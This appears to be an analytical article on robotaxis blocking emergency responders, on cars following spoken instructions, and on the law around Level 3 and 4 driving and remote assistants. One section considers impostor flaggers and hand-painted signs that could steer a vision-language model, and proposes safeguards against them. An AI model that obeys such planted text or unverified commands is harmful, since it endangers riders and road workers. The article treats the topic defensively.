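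TechCrunch found at least six cases in which first responders had to move Waymos, even though the company has its own roadside assistance team. At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, said responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. During the blackout, police had to help clear Waymos from at least four intersections. Waymo's representative said the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders online. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that Waymo still seemed to expect responders to do the work and was only offering to train them to do it better, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

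Waymo answers that first responders asked for the ability to disengage and move its cars. It says it does not want moving cars this way to become the default and prefers that the car leave the lane by itself.

Both positions are reasonable. An officer already beside the car can usually clear the road sooner than anyone the company could send, so removing the option would make emergencies worse. But asking for a way to move a car doesn't mean agreeing to do it regularly and without payment. Six cases are few for a company with thousands of cars, though, and police also spend time on human drivers' breakdowns. If companies had to report every move and pay for the time it took, cities could see how large the burden is, and companies would have a reason to reduce it.

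Some states have begun to require robotaxi companies to prepare for emergencies. After robotaxis blocked responders, Texas adopted rules that call for licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The problem has continued there. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) reports that on 14 September an empty Waymo got into a standoff with a fire engine trying to enter an Austin hotel driveway.

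### Taking help from people nearby

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon and colleagues propose that cars take instructions from people nearby. They base this proposal on a review of 11 incidents, which they sorted by whether perception, planning or control had failed. They then looked for research that could let a car recognise authority, understand spoken instructions and take them into account when planning. A police officer could tell such a car to pull over at the kerb or follow a red car ahead.

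The review argues convincingly that stopping is often not enough, but less convincingly that conversation is the remedy. It suggests understanding instructions, or giving responders a way to communicate with the car, for only three of the 11 incidents. For most of the others it recommends better driving, such as choosing a place to pull over that doesn't block a ramp. The authors did not test a system of their own, and they describe the incidents as a small sample.

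During the grass fire, Waymo's worker understood exactly what the highway patrol wanted, but the car could not do it. A better grasp of language would have helped only if the planner had also been able to make the car turn round on a freeway and drive against the normal direction of traffic.

In Austin, the car could presumably have driven into the garage, since an officer drove it there moments later. But the bystanders shouted "Go!" without saying where. The car was sideways across the road with an ambulance behind it, so moving a few metres in the wrong direction could have blocked the street more completely. To work out where to go, the car would have had to ask the bystanders, or combine the shout with the siren and the free space it could detect.

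### From a sentence to a driving plan

Turning an instruction into a path usually takes two steps. First, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, must find what the words refer to. For "follow behind the red car", it marks one vehicle in the camera image. A planner must then produce a trajectory that follows the instruction and avoids collisions. Researchers train and test these steps on datasets that pair driving scenes with written instructions, such as Talk2Car and doScenes.

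Tandon and colleagues report that models can now do both, at least in simulated or constrained settings. They give no success rate for either step, so it is hard to say how close the methods are to being usable on real roads. Both collections add their instructions to recordings from nuScenes, which includes very few work zones, so a model trained on them would have few examples of scenes like the one at the cones.

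These models still have difficulty with gestures. The review cites research in which they struggled to interpret a pedestrian's moving hands and to reason correctly about the scene. This matters at roadworks because people who direct traffic point as they talk, and an instruction like "go round that way" can't be followed without knowing where they are pointing.

Vision-language models could also answer some of the questions that cars now send to remote assistants, such as which lane a row of cones closes. Models running onboard would need no data link and could help every car at once during a blackout. The review describes no trial of this. In the closest work, Ghosh and colleagues tried to have a model describe roadworks. The results were discouraging, but they date from 2024 and current models are probably much better.

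Even an accurate model might add little if it shared the driving software's mistakes. If both had learned from the same recordings that painted lines are nearly always right, the model would confirm the error it was supposed to catch. A company could test for this by running the model on its logged requests, including the school bus question from Austin, and counting how often the model was wrong when the driving software was wrong.

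### Mistaken, drunk and malicious speakers

Tandon and colleagues point out that current systems for following spoken instructions mostly assume the instruction is valid and unambiguous. They want the car to estimate how well it has understood the instruction and whether the speaker is entitled to give it, then check that the action is feasible, lawful and safe.

The second estimate may matter more than the first. In the night scene, the car estimates a 17% chance that the right lane is closed. If a passer-by who is right 80% of the time says the lane is open, the estimate falls only to about 5%, still far above the 0.1% threshold. A genuine flagger is much more reliable, because the flagger decides who may use the lane. If flaggers wave cars into a closed lane once in 10,000 cases, a wave to the right lowers the estimate to about 0.002%, which is low enough for the car to go.

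If 1% of the people the software identifies as flaggers are not flaggers, and all of that 1% wave cars the wrong way, the estimate after a wave rises to about 0.2%. That is a hundred times higher and no longer good enough. Such a person could be malicious, or just a pedestrian in a bright jacket waving to a friend.

How much proof the car needs should therefore depend on what the person wants it to do.

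| Instruction | Harm if the speaker is wrong or lying | Whom the car could obey |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Delay, or a trapped passenger | Anyone, briefly |
| Move into a clear space nearby | A new obstruction | Anyone, if the car can check the space |
| Enter a closed lane or drive against traffic | A serious crash | A flagger or officer it identifies with confidence, or anyone whose instruction a remote assistant has confirmed |

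Obeying anyone who says "wait" is risky, because a person could use it to hold a car while someone else threatens the rider. After a short wait, the car should contact staff who can look at the scene. Written instructions pose a similar risk, since a model that reads every word in view might follow a hand-painted sign. The car should treat text on a board as evidence about the road, never as a command that overrides its safety checks.

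A remote assistant cannot always tell an impostor from a real road worker either, since anyone can wear a safety vest on video. But the assistant can ask the person who they are, check the answer against the road agency's list of closures, and call the police dispatcher if necessary. These checks take too long when an ambulance is waiting, but there is time for them when an unfamiliar man at the cones wants the car to drive into the closed lane.

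Riders need different rules because they can see the road well but may have poor judgement. If a drunk rider says "stop here" on a freeway, the car could stop at the next safe place, as it would if the rider pressed a stop button. If the same rider says "go right, it's quicker", the car should ignore the suggestion. But a report such as "there are men working in this lane" is a good reason for the car to slow down and check, whether the rider is drunk or sober.

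## Who is legally responsible

If a human driver enters a closed lane, police can fine the driver, and the driver's insurer usually pays for any damage. Nobody can fine an automated driving system (ADS), so the law has to make a person or a company responsible instead. One party may be responsible for traffic offences and another for compensation.

The new UN rules on automated driving set the technical requirements a car must meet for approval and leave fines, prosecution and compensation to each country. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since 2022 a car with an automated driving system can meet that requirement if it complies with national law. The same driver mistake at a row of traffic cones could therefore have different legal consequences in Munich and San Francisco.

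### A driver who misses the takeover request

Suppose a Level 3 car issues a takeover request before it reaches a lane closed by cones. The driver is watching a film and does not respond, and the car enters the lane and hits a barrier.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the term "user-in-charge" for the person who has to take control when the system issues a transition demand. While an authorised system is driving, the user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. The company behind the system instead answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the car's authorisation. A transition demand starts a period in which the user-in-charge has to take control, and the immunity lasts until that period ends.

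Legal responsibility therefore depends heavily on when the crash happens. If the car recognises the closure only four seconds before reaching the barrier and the transition period is ten seconds, the user-in-charge is still immune when the car hits it. If the crash comes after the period has ended, the person could be prosecuted as a driver. But the Act also requires the car to deal safely with someone who does not respond, so such a crash would suggest that the company had failed too. The hardest case is a person who grabs the wheel after three seconds and steers through the gap in the cones, because they are driving again but in a situation the car created.

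Compensation is simpler because, under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The 2024 Act is not yet fully in force, and the government plans to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a person who switches on a Level 3 system and uses it to control the car is still the driver. The driver may look away from the road but has to take over without delay when the car issues a takeover request, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope. A driver who ignores the request can be fined, or prosecuted if someone is hurt. It is less clear whether the driver is liable if the car issues no request, because something like a flashing arrow board is obvious to anyone watching the road, but the law allows the driver to look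 away.

In Germany, an injured person can claim from the insurer of the car's keeper, who is liable even if not at fault. The keeper's maximum liability for deaths and injuries is €10 million when an automated system was driving, twice the usual limit. The car must store the time and position of each takeover request, so a court can check whether the driver had a fair chance to respond.

California's rules divide responsibility less clearly. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a "driver" as someone who drives or physically controls the car when it is not in autonomous mode. Its definitions also apply to cars in commercial use. The person watching the film is a fallback-ready user, not a driver under this definition. If police see the car enter the closed lane in autonomous mode, they can send a notice to the manufacturer. If the person takes the wheel at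 the last moment and enters the lane, they are the driver and can get an ordinary ticket. It may therefore be easier to penalise someone who responds badly than someone who does not respond.

The injured person could still sue the fallback-ready user for negligence, the manufacturer for a defect, or both. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to prove, through insurance, a bond or their own funds, that they can pay damages for collisions their automated cars cause. The owner also needs insurance. Before using the system, a buyer has to accept an agreement confirming that they understand what it can and cannot do. A manufacturer would probably cite this agreement in court against a driver who missed a request to take over.

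There may be less evidence in California than in Germany. California requires a recorder that keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the company has to preserve the data for three years. That minimum covers a request made 10 seconds before the barrier but not an early warning given nearly a minute before it. The rule does not mention the request itself or the driver's response. Manufacturers have to report takeovers that follow a system failure, but a request that nobody answers is not a takeover, so these reports could omit the most important cases.

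### A drunk owner alone in the car

Drink-driving laws often cover people who are not driving. In Britain it is an offence for a person to be "in charge" of a car while over the alcohol limit, unless they can prove there was no likelihood of their driving. Many US states prohibit being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk. These offences let police act before a drunk person drives away.

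A drunk-driving case can depend on whether the person had access to the controls. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, jurors consider whether the person was in the vehicle and had the capability to operate it, even if they were not operating it at the time. A drunk owner behind a working steering wheel has that capability even when an ADS is steering, but a robotaxi rider in the back seat usually does not. If an owner's car locked its pedals and steering wheel for the whole trip, a lawyer could argue that the owner had no more control than the rider.

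A drunk owner using a Level 2 car is legally a drunk driver. Little changes with a Level 3 car in Britain or Germany. The British immunity covers how the car drives, not the condition of the person in the seat, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be prosecuted. Sitting in the back would not avoid liability, because the 2024 Act makes it an offence to use a car on the road without a driver, a user-in-charge or a licensed operator overseeing it. In Germany, the owner who switched on the system is the driver, and the ordinary alcohol limits apply.

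If the drunk British owner's car crashes, the insurer would still have to compensate anyone else who is hurt. The insurer may not have to compensate the owner if the accident was entirely due to the owner's negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate. Switching on a Level 3 system while too drunk to take over could count as such negligence.

The law is harder to apply to a private Level 4 car, which never needs its owner to drive. In Britain, a car authorised to travel without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, a company responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the trip. The owner could then travel as a passenger. German law allows a Level 4 car to operate without a driver if it has a technical supervisor and stays within an approved area. In both countries, an owner who switched to manual driving during the trip would lose a passenger's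 legal protection.

California leaves this case unclear. Its rules define a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle, who may summon it or enter a destination but does not "engage the technology", so an owner who presses the button that starts the ADS is not a passenger. The state's Vehicle Code, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 38750*, defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage, which makes the drunk owner the operator in either seat.

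But a drunk owner who counts as the operator under that section may not be guilty of drink-driving. California's main drink-driving offence applies to a person who drives, and in 1991 the state's Supreme Court held that this requires the person to have caused the vehicle to move. A prosecutor could argue that the owner did this by pressing the button. The owner could reply that a robotaxi rider also causes a car to move by ordering a trip, but isn't considered to be driving it. That argument seems stronger for a car that needs no human fallback, and much weaker for a Level 3 car, which does need one.

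Elsewhere in the United States, the answer may depend on the state. Jesse Keeffe argues in a law-review article that Georgia's existing law already supports holding drunk people in automated cars liable, according to a February 2026 letter to Waymo (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Florida treats an engaged ADS as the vehicle's operator for traffic law, but also prohibits being in actual physical control while drunk. A drunk owner there could therefore be guilty of drink-driving even if the ADS, as operator, was responsible for speeding on the same trip. States could remove the doubt by exempting occupants of Level 4 cars who cannot reach working controls, which would also give manufacturers a reason to lock the controls.

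### A remote assistant whose answer is wrong

In the Austin school bus case, an assistant's wrong answer led to a violation. Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of the ADS counts as the operator when police assess compliance with traffic law, so a citation would go to the company and not to the assistant in Michigan. Fining the company is sensible because it wrote the question, trained the assistant and decided how much weight the car gives to an answer. If a child had been hurt, the family would probably sue the company too, since employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

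In California, a police officer who saw the same violation could issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance, a form that became available on 1 July 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the notice as enabling police to cite companies for moving violations. But the notice is weaker than an ordinary ticket. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that it has no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do when it receives one.

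After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV may therefore depend on the company to report its own violation. The officer must record the time, the place, the alleged offence and that the ADS was engaged, but cannot know whether a remote assistant told the car to go. The DMV can ask the company for more information, but unless it asks about remote assistance, it could mistake a remote assistant's wrong answer for a software fault.

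German law deals with remote advice more directly. Shi and colleagues explain that a Level 4 car must move to a minimal risk condition if continuing would break a traffic rule. The technical supervisor can then approve or suggest a manoeuvre, but the car must refuse any manoeuvre that could endanger someone.

The car has a safety reason to refuse a path into a closed lane if a worker is standing there, but not if its sensors find the lane empty. If the supervisor wrongly approves a path into an empty closed lane and the car follows it, there is no driver to fine. The keeper's insurance would cover any damage, and German law requires it to cover the supervisor as well. The supervisor could also be liable for negligence. If nothing was damaged, it is less certain who committed the traffic offence, because the car did the driving and the supervisor only approved the path.

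The ordinary rules for drivers fit a remote driver much better than they fit a supervisor, because a remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle. Germany regulates the two jobs separately, and its ordinance on remote driving is temporary.

In Britain, the licensed operator would be responsible to the regulator if its staff gave a car wrong advice, while the company behind the automated driving system (ADS) would be responsible if the car should have rejected that advice. The two companies may blame each other, which is not possible when a single company, such as Waymo, does both jobs. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not treat someone who only gives advice as the car's driver. A remote assistant whose gross negligence caused a death could still be prosecuted under general criminal law, but an honest mistake about fallen cones would fall far short of gross negligence.

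### Restrictions as a stronger penalty

A fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a company with thousands of cars, so regulators probably have more influence through its permit. Before April 2026, the California DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the department instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly.

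The new rules let the California DMV impose smaller restrictions. It can limit the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or require a person on board. If it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish, the restriction takes effect immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

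The department used this power in its November order barring Waymo from freeways. The rules also allow it to immediately suspend any vehicles under an open federal recall of their ADS. Waymo's second closed-lane recall, filed eight days after the order, still had no permanent fix at the end of November, so the department could arguably have later suspended far more of the company's service. The narrower order covered the roads where workers were in danger and allowed city trips to continue.

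The department can impose a restriction whatever the cause of a violation. If remote assistants kept sending cars into closed lanes, for example, it could bar the cars from those roads without first proving whether the software or the staff were at fault. But it has to learn of the problem first. Under the April rules, companies now report immobilisations instead of disengagements, and a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes until an assistant answers, and then drives on, does not count.

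Manufacturers must also certify that they continually update their maps to match changes in the road, using reliable public information where appropriate. If a road agency had published the closure in the night scene and the company had ignored it, the DMV could have a simpler case based on this certification than if it had to argue about which cones the car should have recognised.

### Legal duties on remote staff

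California now has separate requirements for people who advise automated cars and people who drive them remotely. The table covers vehicles below 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which includes robotaxis.

| Subject | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid driving licence | Valid licence held for at least three years, and a state permit |
| Driving record | No rule | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with injury or death, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
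| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of driving task |
| Fatigue | No rule | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk |
| Location | No rule | No rule |
| Stopping the car | Must be able to bring it to a controlled stop | Must be able to bring it to a controlled stop |

The DMV told the Assembly that it accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines. Neither remote assistants nor people who steer robotaxis remotely have a limit on their working hours. By contrast, remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for only 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, and California's taxi drivers must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving.

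The rules are stricter for remote drivers because remote drivers can cause a crash directly. The difference is reasonable for driving records, which are a poor measure of how well someone interprets a video, but harder to justify for fatigue, since a tired assistant can misread an arrow board as easily as a tired driver can. In an emergency, assistants must be able to immobilise the car, and either let a police officer or firefighter move it or make it move as that person directs. Under BSI's definition, a remote person who makes an immediate safety-critical intervention is driving, whereas in California an assistant can stop the car and remain an assistant.

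California does not limit latency, but a company must state the average and maximum delay in its safety case, the structured argument it gives the DMV that its cars are safe. The safety case must also describe how the company tested that its operations work despite the delay, and cover response times and what assistants can see. This approach seems better than one fixed limit for every kind of question, but each company chooses the standard it tests itself against, and the public cannot compare the results unless someone publishes them.

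The record-keeping rules have a similar gap. Companies have to keep a list of staff and the requests each is certified to answer, but the rules on remote staff do not require a log of the answers. German law is better on this point because it requires the keeper of the car to store data when a technical supervisor intervenes. These data include commands and information sent to the car from outside, as well as network delay and bandwidth. After a wrong turn at the cones, an investigator could use them to see what the supervisor sent and whether the connection was slow. When a car has stopped after a minimal risk manoeuvre, the German supervisor also has to investigate and document why it made the manoeuvre before it leaves its stopped state.

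According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Florida is the only state that requires remote operators to be in the United States, and it also requires them to have a driving licence. The state defines a remote operator mainly as someone who engages or monitors the vehicle from elsewhere. Waymo operates in Miami, and its assistants do not watch particular cars between requests. The company could therefore argue that an assistant who answers one question about traffic cones is neither engaging nor monitoring the car. An opponent could reply that the assistant is monitoring the car, because answering requires looking at its surroundings.

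The Office argues for keeping staff in the country partly on security grounds, warning that hostile actors could take over an overseas centre and that foreign laws might apply to the data there. The risk from a takeover depends on how much control staff have over the cars. Someone who seized a remote-driving centre could steer them, whereas false advice from a remote-assistance centre would first have to pass the cars' own checks. The Austin case showed that those checks may not catch a false answer about a signal.

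Britain's Act leaves most of the detail on licensed operators to regulations. Until those are complete, it is unclear whether remote assistants for vehicles in Britain will have to hold a licence, take rest breaks or work from within the country.

### Whether advice should be regulated as driving

No US federal standard covers remote assistance, partly because the federal government has long regulated vehicles while the states license drivers. A remote assistant is not part of the vehicle, and the industry says assistants are not drivers either. Senator Markey's office noted in its February letter that no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober at work. California's April rules address remote drivers' past convictions but add no explicit sobriety rule for assistants on duty.

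After publishing its findings in March, the office asked NHTSA to investigate. In its letter, the office accepted that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard, but argued that they can add new risks without proper oversight. The same day, the senator announced plans for a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, latency and qualifications, and impose strict reporting requirements. NHTSA's own work so far points towards voluntary guidance.

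The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) analyses a state bill that would set requirements for remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians who attend stuck cars. The bill includes civil penalties for violations, whereas the police notices carry none. The Office of Congressman Bob Latta's *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a broader federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as a way to clarify NHTSA's authority and make crash data more transparent.

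The companies argue that advice should not be treated as driving because the ADS performs the whole driving task and can reject an assistant's suggestions. Rules written for drivers would then fit assistants badly, since an assistant has no brake pedal, may help 100 cars in a shift, and could become personally liable for a crash that the car should have prevented. Fear of prosecution might also make assistants slow to answer or reluctant to admit mistakes. These are good reasons not to give an assistant a driver's liability.

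Senator Markey's office compares remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who help airline captains decide routes and altitudes from the ground. Dispatchers never touch the controls, yet US law requires them to hold a certificate. The comparison is imperfect, but in a way that strengthens the case for regulating remote assistants. A dispatcher works with a trained captain who can recognise a bad plan, while an automated car may be unable to detect a bad answer about which lane is open.

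California's approach is promising because it sets duties for remote assistants without calling them drivers. It would be more convincing with rules to limit fatigue, an explicit ban on working while impaired, and a log of every answer that changed what a car did. The company should remain responsible for violations, with personal penalties only for assistants who were drunk or deliberately gave a false answer. If an assistant misread fallen traffic cones in good faith, the log would help the regulator find out whether the image, the question or the training caused the mistake.
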